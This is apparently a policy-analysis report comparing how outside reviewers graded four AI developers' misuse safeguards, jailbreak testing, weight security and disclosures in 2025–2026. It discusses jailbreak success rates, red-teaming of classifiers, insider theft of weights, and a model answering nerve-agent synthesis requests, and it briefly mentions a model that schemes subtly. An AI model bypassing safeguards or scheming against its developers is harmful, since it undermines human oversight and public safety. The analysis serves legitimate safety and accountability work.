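The 1% figure establishes little because its meaning depends on which jailbreak xAI used and how hard anyone tried to improve it. Anthropic's classifiers stopped 99.7% of the examples in an automated test of known jailbreaks, but the company's bug bounty and other testing had found several methods that got some dangerous information out. A determined attacker needs only one method that works, which a low average success rate doesn't rule out.

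Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 didn't refuse direct requests about synthesising sarin, a nerve agent. This seems inconsistent with xAI's claim to filter chemical weapons abuse, though he allows that it may be intentional and that the filters may be narrow but effective. Anthropic's safeguards aren't meant to block sarin's chemical formula either, though they often do. But a formula helps an attacker much less than synthesis instructions. As of August, nobody had published an outside assessment that could show whether xAI's filters work as intended.

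Outside tests of Grok 4's knowledge of biology suggest that xAI's safeguards were needed, though answering questions isn't the same as making a weapon. In SecureBio results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, Grok 4 scored 51.4% on practical questions about human pathogens, while human experts scored 30.8% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. On molecular biology, Grok 4 scored 51.7% and the experts 32.4%.

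### Reasons for withholding details

Anthropic and OpenAI have both explained why they keep some of their evidence private. Anthropic says it withholds specifics of the attacks it worries about most to avoid making attempted misuse more likely. It also keeps its documentation on safeguards in other companies' environments internal, citing confidentiality. This is consistent with its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which the company promises to publish key materials about its models with sensitive information removed. OpenAI keeps its full Safeguards Report internal because, it says, some details could help attackers.

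These reasons are persuasive for details such as which pathogen a company fears most or exactly how a jailbreak worked. But withholding information also prevents outsiders from checking part of the argument. Anthropic's policy requires a "compelling case" that it has mapped the serious threats, but the details of that case are internal. If Anthropic overlooked a likely route to a weapon, readers of the public report couldn't tell.

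Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for omitting basic facts. Anthropic and OpenAI described their classifiers and published success rates without revealing a method of attack. Google DeepMind could have confirmed that its classifiers block answers, and xAI could have defined "filters", at little apparent risk. Stein-Perlman reports no explanation from either company for omitting these details.

### Protecting the weights

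None of these safeguards would stop someone who had stolen the model's weights from misusing it. Stein-Perlman rates protection against theft on a scale of security levels (SLs) that goes up to SL5. He thinks SL3 is appropriate for the models of 2025, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Real assurance would take SL5, but he doesn't think even a safety-focused company should be the only one to adopt it, partly because less careful rivals would rush ahead.

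Anthropic claims to be highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercriminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies. The claim excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with comparable resources. Stein-Perlman thinks this would be adequate for current models if true. His doubt is about the insiders Anthropic also excludes, meaning anyone who has access to systems that process the weights or can request it temporarily. He suspects this covers many employees. Since many outsiders can hack an employee's account or computer, a company vulnerable to its insiders is vulnerable to many outsiders too. He presumes Anthropic couldn't have met the old version of the standard, given the timing of the May amendment that excluded insiders.

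Anthropic does have defences against the people it excludes from its claim. Access to the weights requires a second person's approval, a physical security key and a stated reason, and the permission expires automatically. A hacker who took over one account would still need that approval. But Anthropic doesn't promise that these measures would stop a sophisticated insider. How much the exclusion weakens the claim depends largely on how many employees can request access, and neither Anthropic's description of the controls nor Stein-Perlman's essay gives that number.

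Anthropic supports its claim mostly by listing measures, not by reporting results. Its limits on outgoing data are "preliminary", and it expects it will take time to make them tight enough that undetected theft is very difficult. It employs outside experts to attack its systems but doesn't report how far they got. It gives stronger evidence for its classifiers, reporting how many people tried to break them and how many succeeded.

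Stein-Perlman is unfair to Anthropic when he writes that the companies avoid discussing whether a model stolen by a skilled thief could then spread to extremists. Anthropic briefly discusses this scenario in its safeguards report and considers it unlikely, because the weights are hard to steal and because it expects to notice a widely available copy and get it shut down. The second reason isn't very reassuring, since people who have already downloaded a copy can keep using it.

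In a short passage on security, OpenAI lists general measures such as access control, monitoring and an insider-risk programme, but doesn't say which attackers they could stop. Stein-Perlman guesses that OpenAI's security is slightly above SL2. In his July post he added that OpenAI never explicitly said it had met its own security standard for a "High" model, and that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim.

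Google DeepMind says it meets SL2, the level its framework recommends. It doesn't justify this modest claim, but Stein-Perlman finds it "totally credible". He objects that SL2 is too low to prevent misuse of current models.

xAI claims that its security is sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Stein-Perlman calls this very implausible. Few technology companies are that secure, even Google doesn't claim to be, and xAI gave no evidence. He also points out that on the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. That was a leak of user data, which a company may guard less closely than its weights, so it counts against xAI's general care more than against this particular claim.

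### Why Stein-Perlman worries more about theft and misalignment

Stein-Perlman is fairly mild about the four companies' misuse safeguards in his August essay, conceding in the subtitle that they "might be fine". As his scorecard weights suggest, he considers misuse through a company's own service a smaller problem than theft of model weights or misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. He expects the existing approach, which uses classifiers to block dangerous answers, to improve somewhat but otherwise stay the same.

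His concern about theft is mostly about later models. If a developer builds AI that greatly speeds up AI research and someone immediately steals it, slowing down for safety would risk letting the thief overtake the developer. Preventing such a theft would take SL5 security. Anthropic is the only one of the four that says it wants to protect its weights from states, and he doesn't think it is on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans stop at SL4, OpenAI intends to write a stricter standard later, and xAI says nothing about future security.

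He finds the plans for misalignment even weaker. Anthropic promises that once its AI can do the work of a junior researcher, it will explain how it has reduced the risk, but it says little about how it will reduce it. Google DeepMind's plan is good in the abstract but lacks the detail to be credible. OpenAI doesn't make clear when its safeguards would apply. xAI proposes to measure how often its models lie and train them to be more honest, but this would miss a model that schemes subtly.

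Stein-Perlman worries when companies do poorly even at the much easier tasks of stopping misuse through a service and keeping out ordinary hackers. The argument is stronger for security than for misuse, because Anthropic and OpenAI had at least published decent evidence that their classifiers worked, while no company had shown that it could keep criminals away from its model weights.

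## What academic reviews of the same companies found

In the second half of 2025, researchers at universities and policy institutes published three reviews of what AI companies disclose. The researchers didn't set out to grade misuse safeguards, so their scores can't replace the scorecards' scores. But they published detailed criteria, and in two of the reviews at least two people usually scored each item separately. Those two reviews therefore depend less on one person's judgement than AI Lab Watch does.

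### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM is a checklist of what a company should disclose when it reports tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six categories and covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score a model.

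| Category | What a model report should contain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns, the results that would indicate or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how reliable the grading was |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques testers used to draw out the model's full ability |
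| Performance | Average or best scores, their statistical uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts did and how testers recruited them, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, predictions for later models, time allowed for review before release, and disagreements |

McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard addresses the quality of reporting, not of the tests or the conclusions. A company could do well on the standard by fully describing a poor test.

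The only criterion that directly concerns safeguards is that the company should specify which ones were active during the test. A model that refuses dangerous questions will get a low score even if it knows the answers, so someone who jailbreaks it could get much more help than the score suggests.

### Applying STREAM to o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the standard, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available in spring 2025. All three came out before the standard, so the companies weren't trying to meet it. The comparison leaves out xAI. One condition for inclusion was a voluntary commitment to test for chemical and biological risks. For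 this, the researchers cite the White House commitments of 2023, which xAI hadn't signed.

For each benchmark, the researchers judged whether the company had satisfied each criterion fully, partially or not at all. Partial credit required everything on a list of minimum details, and full credit required all or most of a longer list. Two researchers usually graded each benchmark separately, though only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then discussed disagreements and occasionally settled one by majority vote. The researchers sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. A company could still earn credit for a detail it withheld for security reasons if an independent party vouched for it.

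| Report | Benchmark | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on repairing laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench, on biology research tasks (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A virology test and a test of weapons-related knowledge (its joint best results) | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. Google DeepMind provided about a quarter of the recommended information even on its best-documented benchmarks, while OpenAI and Anthropic provided about half on theirs. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is too small to mean much, because Reed and colleagues say reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements.

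The companies could fill many of the gaps by copying each other. Taking the best example of each criterion from any of the three reports, the researchers found 16 of 23 at least partially satisfied and eight fully satisfied. (They probably count 23 here, not 28, because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.)

When the researchers added the human experts' scores that Google DeepMind had left out, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favored Gemini, because the experts had to pick out every correct answer while Gemini had to find only one. However, Google DeepMind was the only one of the three companies to give confidence intervals for its virology score.

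OpenAI also used the easier version of the virology test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had therefore hidden a real improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. OpenAI did clearly explain how it changed another test, ProtocolQA, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

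Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers can't tell whether the test requires a model to recall facts or to plan the steps of making a weapon. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how results on several benchmarks would combine to change its risk assessment.

There were seven criteria that none of the companies met. No company gave sample questions, fully described its elicitation methods or said what concrete results would have changed its conclusions. The last omission was also Stein-Perlman's main complaint about these companies' reports in June 2025. Security concerns may explain some of these omissions, but Reed and colleagues suggest ways around them, such as removing a pathogen's name from a sample question or showing the elicitation methods to an independent reviewer.

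This supports the view that outsiders couldn't properly check the companies' claims about dangerous abilities in spring 2025. It provides almost no evidence about whether their safeguards worked. Of the models compared, only Claude Opus 4 depended on safeguards, and Anthropic put its main evidence about those in a separate report. STREAM also excludes studies of how much a model helps people and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, so it would not cover OpenAI's trial with novices or Anthropic's jailbreak challenge.

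### The White House commitments

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on product safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not xAI.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's own wording, and gave each company one point or none on each indicator. A company earned a point only if documents it had published showed that it did what the indicator describes. It could therefore miss points for things it did but hadn't disclosed, although only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

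Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them (75.6%), compared with about 50% if both had scored by coin toss. The whole team discussed the other 117 and published a reason for every final score.

| Commitment | Indicators | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 100% | 67% | 100% | 35% |
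| Information sharing | 4 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 67% | 33% | 67% | 23% |
| Outside reporting of weaknesses | 2 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 34% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| All eight commitments | 30 | 80% | 77% | 83% | 53% |

OpenAI had the highest overall score, one point above Anthropic, but that lead comes from commitments that have little to do with misuse, such as supporting education and medical research. On the first four commitments in the table, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned 11 of 12 points and Google earned seven. Anthropic also earned two more points than OpenAI for public reporting.

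All three companies earned the point for red-teaming by outsiders. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts, OpenAI had set up a network of specialists, and Google had used a few independent groups. The point was easy to earn, though, since Cohere got it just for taking part in a public red-teaming event.

Google lost a point for the range of risks it tested because its report didn't cover what happens when a model uses tools or interacts with other systems. Anthropic got the point, and the published reason mentions its tests on national security, CBRN weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use. The scorers may have been stricter with Google. Google's other deduction on testing is easier to defend, because Google described three kinds of outside testing of Gemini without giving the results, while Anthropic and OpenAI reported some of theirs.

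The scoring of rewards for finding weaknesses looks unfair to Google. The White House asked companies either to offer bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses in their models or to include AI in their existing bug bounties. Google did the latter, but Wang and colleagues treated the two options as separate indicators, so Google got only half marks for doing what it had promised.

On security, Anthropic earned points for protecting its model weights and for having a programme to detect insider threats. OpenAI had no published insider programme but earned points for secure research environments and a system that controls access to the weights. Google earned only the point for limiting access. The points show that a measure exists but don't indicate how strong it is. Anthropic's insider programme earned full credit, though its ASL-3 security standard later excluded sophisticated insiders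 from the threats it covers.

The average for weight security also depends on how the researchers scored Palantir. In their results, they gave it full marks because it doesn't appear to develop frontier models, which produces the 23% average in the table. Their abstract reports 17%, which is the average if Palantir scores zero.

The results are decent evidence that by the end of 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had documented more outside testing and more channels for reporting weaknesses than most signatories. They can't confirm that either company's misuse safeguards were good. No indicator measures whether a company uses classifiers, how often its models refuse dangerous requests or how well it detects repeat offenders. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them.

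The scores from Wang and colleagues are also too early to cover the safeguards that the companies disclosed in 2025. Wang and colleagues assessed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.0 and o1, and they stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024, almost five months before Anthropic announced the protections for Claude Opus 4.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Unlike the other two reviews, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes xAI. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their flagship models. The average was just under 41 points. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36, far below IBM's 95.

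Many of the indicators concern matters such as training data, energy use and customers. Five deal with what the index calls model mitigations:

- which measures the company applied to the model after its main training
- which risks each measure addresses
- how well the measures work
- whether outsiders have the code and prompts to repeat the tests
- how the company prevents theft of the weights

The questions about effectiveness and repeatable tests are more relevant to misuse safeguards than anything in the other two rubrics. But the index measures disclosure, so a company can earn credit for publishing evidence that a safeguard works badly.

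Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy every indicator that OpenAI satisfied, except one on bug bounties and one on data retention. Neither is among the five indicators on mitigations, so Anthropic did at least as well as OpenAI on each of the five, even though OpenAI had submitted its own transparency report and Anthropic hadn't. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports generally scored considerably higher.

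xAI's low total confirms that it disclosed little overall, but it isn't a measure of its filters against biological and chemical weapons requests. Even full marks on all five mitigation indicators would fit within a total of 14.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by six and Anthropic's by five. The researchers substantially changed the indicators between the two editions, so these declines don't show that the companies became more secretive about safeguards.

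Because the three reviews came from overlapping teams, their agreement is also weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write the STREAM standard, the White House study and the transparency index, and his colleague Kevin Klyman worked on the study and the index. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the index's scores.

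## Where the verdicts agreed, where they diverged, and why

The academic reviews did not grade misuse safeguards, so a comparison has to rely on SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index. Their overall scores also cover governance, safety research and much else, so comparing the narrowest misuse-related result from each is fairer.

For SaferAI, the relevant result is the score for deployment measures, the safeguards against misuse of a model in service. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 risk-management criteria. To do well on deployment measures, a company has to define its safeguards precisely and show that they would be strong enough. For AI Lab Watch, the relevant result is Stein-Perlman's last misuse prevention score, from September 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI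 Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) has no misuse category, so the nearest equivalent is Current Harms, one of six domains in which expert reviewers gave letter grades.

| Company | SaferAI: deployment measures | AI Lab Watch: misuse prevention | AI Safety Index: Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 14% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 40% | 9% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 40% | 4% | C |
| xAI | 19% | 1% | F |

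The Current Harms grade covers much more than misuse. Four of its seven indicators are sets of safety benchmarks. One of these, from the Center for AI Safety, tests for deception and overconfidence as well as resistance to jailbreaks and bioweapon misuse. The other three are whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, whether it marks AI-generated output, and how well it protects user data. Reviewers could weight the seven as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out a grade for misuse alone.

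SaferAI's 40% and AI Lab Watch's 14% for Anthropic measure different things, so the percentages can't be compared across columns. Only the order of the companies and the gaps between them within each column are meaningful.

### What the graders agreed on

xAI comes last of the four in every column. SaferAI gave it less than half of what it gave the others. In the Index, xAI is probably at least a full grade point behind OpenAI. The institute seems to round down (Alibaba Cloud's overall 0.98 earned a D-, although a D is worth 1.0), which would put xAI's average below 0.7 and OpenAI's at 1.7 or more. AI Lab Watch adds less, because xAI's 1% is so close to Google DeepMind's 4%.

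xAI was not always the worst company in the wider field. Cohere, Magic and Naver scored lower than xAI on SaferAI's deployment measures, and Stein-Perlman gave Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek nothing for misuse prevention.

No company came near full marks, though a C+ is a passing grade. Three companies share the highest deployment score among the twelve that SaferAI rated, 40%, and on its scale even 50% means important gaps remain. But the standards are demanding. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an aspirational benchmark, and Stein-Perlman was judging how well companies were preparing for more dangerous models than those of 2025. A company could fall well short of these standards and still stop most would-be attackers.

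The graders' agreement that outsiders rarely check safeguards is more convincing. In SaferAI's review, only OpenAI and G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write, described any process for outside verification of deployment measures. Both left it optional and scored 25% on that criterion. Anthropic got 10% for saying it would seek outside input, and Google DeepMind and xAI got 0%. xAI promised external tests of its safeguards in its February 2025 draft but dropped the promise in August. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

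The Index's reviewers also complained that companies' outside evaluators weren't truly independent, though this criticism was mostly about tests of dangerous abilities. The Index's summer 2025 edition used one-off tests of safeguard robustness by the UK AI Security Institute and the technology company Cisco. The winter edition dropped both because its publisher had no way to repeat them on newer models.

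These checks were scarce, but OpenAI's system card showed that the UK institute and FAR.AI both attacked ChatGPT Agent's safeguards before its launch. SaferAI's low scores mean that companies hadn't committed to such checks in their frameworks.

### How independent the graders were

Some of the agreement comes from shared material, so the three overall rankings that put Anthropic first are not independent findings. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and took some of its evidence on safety research from AI Lab Watch. SaferAI's paper cites AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded cyber-ability thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

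But the evidence for Current Harms included none of the borrowed material. The benchmarks come from Stanford, the TrustLLM project and the Center for AI Safety, and outsiders can run such tests on a model even if its developer publishes nothing. Poor documentation alone could explain xAI's scores from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, but it explains the F much less well. Since the director of the Center for AI Safety advises xAI, any bias in the center's tests would more likely have helped the company. The F is good evidence of wider safety problems at xAI, though it doesn't separately measure the safeguards against biological weapons.

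The reviewers also graded the frameworks for themselves, and their grades differed from SaferAI's. In winter 2025 they gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+, the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, while SaferAI had scored it at 20% overall, against 34% for Anthropic's and 33% for OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) had given Google DeepMind's framework only a D+. The grade rose after the company issued a new version that SaferAI considered weaker in several respects. Stelling and colleagues marked that version down for vaguer thresholds and more discretion. Google DeepMind had also completed the institute's survey between the two editions, which may have helped its grade.

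xAI's framework produced a similar disagreement. The institute credited it with quantitative thresholds. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI only 10% for numerical capability thresholds and nothing for numerical safeguard targets, and noted that it had removed specific capability thresholds from its draft. The institute may have been thinking of a different number, xAI's definition of the harm it wants to prevent: more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

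### Google DeepMind's three different results

Google DeepMind ties with Anthropic on SaferAI's deployment measures but scores less than a third as high as Anthropic at AI Lab Watch. It beats OpenAI on Current Harms.

The tie owes something to a coarse scale. SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got 50% for defining their safeguards, which counts for 60% of the deployment score, and 25% for showing that the safeguards would suffice, which counts for 40%. The result is 40% for all three, but they fell short in different ways:

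- Anthropic gave details of its baseline protections but only general aims for the stricter ASL-3 ones.
- OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" in some detail without committing itself to using them.
- Google DeepMind listed measures that it "may include" once a model crosses a threshold for misuse.

SaferAI's deployment scores also don't reflect a difference in outside verification, where OpenAI got 25% and Google DeepMind got zero. That criterion changes the deployment score only when it exceeds the weighted average of the other two, and neither company's result did. The tied companies scored differently on a separate set of criteria, about the targets that safeguards must meet. OpenAI got 43%, Anthropic 30% and Google DeepMind 25%. xAI also got 25%, so its last place depends partly on which criteria one counts as being about misuse.

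The larger reason for the tie is that SaferAI read only the frameworks. Its score left out Anthropic's safeguards report, with its jailbreak challenge and classifier tests, and OpenAI's system cards. The two companies differed most from Google DeepMind in those documents. Stelling and colleagues marked Anthropic down for vagueness about ASL-3 protections that it had described at length in another document.

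AI Lab Watch took model cards into account, so the thin model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is the most likely reason Google DeepMind scored 4%.

For Current Harms, where Google DeepMind got a C, the institute used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the company's flagship, not Deep Think, so the benchmark results don't show how well Deep Think's safeguards work. Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI is also fragile. If the institute rounds domain grades down, Google DeepMind's C and OpenAI's C- could be almost equal or nearly 0.6 points apart. A domain grade needs only three reviewers, so one reviewer changing a grade by a whole letter could move the average by a third of a point.

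OpenAI's C- may have had little to do with weapons. The institute urged the company to do more to prevent "AI psychosis and suicide" and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims. A bioweapons classifier has no bearing on either. In summer 2025, OpenAI had scored a B on Current Harms and Google DeepMind a C+. Both companies got a C in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

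The three results for Google DeepMind can therefore all be right. In 2025 its promises were about as incomplete as its main rivals', it published much less evidence than they did, and its main model did moderately well on general safety tests. Whether the Deep Think safeguards could withstand a skilled attacker remains unknown.

### Why Meta outranked Google DeepMind at SaferAI

SaferAI's review gave Meta 21% overall, one point more than Google DeepMind. The other graders placed Google DeepMind well above Meta. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Index gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D in winter 2025.

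Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta promised more than Google DeepMind about modelling how risks could lead to harm (scoring 41% to 13%) and about looking for new risks after release (75% to 18%). Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording, such as saying that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other graders also considered research and model cards, which helped Google DeepMind.

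SaferAI ranked Meta above Google DeepMind overall but scored Google DeepMind higher on deployment measures, 40% to 25%. The overall ranking is therefore misleading as a comparison of the two companies' misuse safeguards.

The overall order also depends on the weights. SaferAI gives equal weight to four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. Risk treatment is the one that contains deployment measures, along with security and monitoring. If it made up half of the total and the other three shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta:

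| Company | Equal weights | Risk treatment at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3% | 36.5% |
| OpenAI | 33.3% | 34.8% |
| Meta | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 20.3% | 22.5% |
| xAI | 16.0% | 12.3% |

Meta and Google DeepMind swap places once risk treatment counts for slightly more than a third of the overall score. With the slightly different dimension scores in SaferAI's appendix, they swap at about 43%. Anthropic stays first and xAI last of the five under both weightings, so the reweighting casts doubt only on the narrow gap between Meta and Google DeepMind.

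### What caused the differences

| | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the misuse-related score judges | Promises in safety frameworks | Public information on what companies do | Mostly test results for one flagship model per company |
| Standard | Practices from other high-risk industries | Readiness for models that could enable catastrophe | Absolute standards, applied by expert reviewers |
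| Share of the overall score | 4.4% | 12% | One-sixth |
| Latest evidence | Frameworks up to September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | November 8, 2025 |

The graders disagreed about misuse mostly because they judged different things. A company can promise a safeguard, publish evidence about it, or sell a model that does well in outside tests, and none of these guarantees the others. SaferAI used to consider all public documents, including model cards, but stopped because companies publish such different amounts and because a model card isn't a lasting commitment. The change made its comparison more even but removed the best evidence about whether safeguards work.

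Whether a grader judges present or future models affects how high the scores are more than it affects their order. AI Lab Watch sets its standard for future models, which keeps every misuse score low. SaferAI also looks ahead to some extent, and it marked Anthropic down for setting no safeguard targets beyond ASL-3. The Index's benchmarks apply only to existing models. A company with strong classifiers but no plan for its next generation of models should therefore do better on Current Harms than with the other two graders.

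Weights strongly affect the overall rankings, but they can't explain the disagreement over Google DeepMind's safeguards, which also appears in the narrow scores. Each total depends little on misuse, as the shares in the table show. If SaferAI had given Anthropic 100% for deployment measures instead of 40%, the company's overall score would have risen by less than three points.

Dates explain only part of the disagreement. Stein-Perlman finished scoring about a week before Google DeepMind published its new framework, so only the other two graders could consider it. But the Deep Think card came out in August, early enough for both him and the Index's winter reviewers. Dates matter more when comparing editions of the Index. Most of the summer's disclosures came too late for the summer 2025 edition, and the winter edition had newer models, some different indicators and two new reviewers. Any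 of these could have contributed to OpenAI's fall from B to C-, so the drop doesn't show that its misuse safeguards got worse.

### Silence and weakness

Two of the graders acknowledge that a low score may reflect poor transparency rather than poor practice. The Future of Life Institute says it has difficulty telling the two apart, and Stelling and colleagues say a company with strong internal practices might score below one with weaker practices but clearer documents.

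A company can also raise its score by writing more. If Google DeepMind rewrote its framework to define its safeguards in substantial detail, and SaferAI raised that criterion from 50% to 75%, the company's deployment score would rise from 40% to 55%, the highest of all twelve companies, even if it changed none of its classifiers.

SaferAI's results give some reason to think that companies' written commitments can differ from their practice. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers. Those companies may have good practices that the leaders should copy, but Stelling and colleagues point out that ambitious promises may also be easier to publish when a company faces less pressure to carry them out. xAI is a clearer example, because it promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released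 Grok 4 without a model card.

Current Harms is less exposed to this problem because a company can't improve a benchmark result by describing its safeguards more fully, though it could still tune a model for well-known tests. Benchmarks also reveal little about account bans, vetted access or other safeguards outside the model.

SaferAI defends giving low scores when companies disclose nothing mainly by saying that it chose criteria for things companies ought to document publicly. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but Stelling and colleagues consider that part of what makes a framework useful. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so breaking a written commitment can have consequences that dropping a private practice doesn't.

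If graders assumed that undisclosed safeguards were good, they would also create a bad incentive, because the companies with the most to hide would gain the most. Developers could instead show an independent examiner the details that are too sensitive to publish. SaferAI's scoring allows for this by letting strong outside verification replace the rest of the deployment score, so a company could in principle earn full marks while publishing little about how its safeguards work. No company got more than 25% through outside verification.

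This is a good reason to give little credit to safeguards that outsiders can't check, but the scores still aren't estimates of danger.

### A common standard for reporting safeguards

Much of this trouble arises because companies choose what to measure and report. In 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report with seven recommendations. It does for safeguards roughly what the STREAM checklist does for tests of dangerous abilities, and it also proposes shared tests.

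GovAI's researchers want companies to report how their safeguards perform on the same benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each reported success rates on different test material, so graders could not compare them. The researchers also want companies to report how often their safeguards block harmless prompts, so that none can look safe simply by refusing to discuss biology.

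A standard account of robustness would include how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they do. A jailbreak that takes an expert 50 hours and degrades the model's answers is much less dangerous than one that works in minutes and leaves the model's abilities intact.

The three scorecards give one result per company, but a company's safeguards can vary. OpenAI's controls on GPT-5 differ between its own chatbot and other firms' products, and Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its classifiers. GovAI's researchers would have companies report on each major way of using a model, which would let a grader find the least protected one. They also support access programmes for vetted scientists, but want extra oversight wherever a company relaxes the model's restrictions.

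Under two further recommendations, companies would disclose more about how their safeguards change. They would specify how the safeguards become stricter as a model gives more help with biology, even within the same capability tier, and report how they reassess them after new findings, such as a newly discovered jailbreak. A grader could then compare a company's response with what it had said it would do.

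GovAI's researchers also sketch "safeguard levels" that combine several kinds of evidence to indicate which attackers a product's safeguards could withstand. Unlike a C+ or 14%, such a level could show that a product is safe enough against a lone novice but not against an organised group.

The proposals are incomplete. Existing tests mostly examine safeguards in the model itself, and GovAI's framework, which also covers access controls and monitoring, is only preliminary. Even with shared benchmarks, someone outside the company would have to repeat its tests to provide independent figures. A company could refuse to report any results, but graders would then know exactly which ones were missing.

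## Whether the developers responded

Between July 2025 and July 2026, the four developers responded to the scorecards mostly by answering the graders' questions. They seldom disputed their grades in public, and there is little sign that they changed their safeguards or disclosures to fix the specific faults the graders had found in 2025.

### Answering the survey

Before each edition of the *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute sends companies a questionnaire about matters they haven't made public. The summer 2025 questionnaire had 34 questions, and companies had almost three weeks to reply. According to the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI and xAI replied, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

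| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No reply | Replied | Replied |
| OpenAI | Replied | Replied | Replied |
| Google DeepMind | No reply | Replied | Replied |
| xAI | Replied | Replied | No reply |

Cumming (2025) wrote in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the winter results, that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". It was the first round in which five replied, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new, since OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai had also replied in the summer. In summer 2026, Meta, which had not replied in either 2025 edition, took part and xAI stopped, so the number of American companies replying stayed at four out of five.

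Replying takes a company little effort and earns it credit, because completing the survey is one of ten indicators in the index's Information Sharing domain. xAI's grade in that domain fell from C to D in the edition whose survey it skipped, though the other nine indicators may also have contributed.

Nearly half of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing. Most of what the survey added on misuse safeguards comes from the answers to six questions about outside testing before release.

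OpenAI gave the fullest answers. In June 2025 it said the UK AI Security Institute had received an early version of o3's safeguards as well as the model itself. By the winter it reported that the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested GPT-5's safeguards, and that FAR.AI and the security company Gray Swan had looked for jailbreaks.

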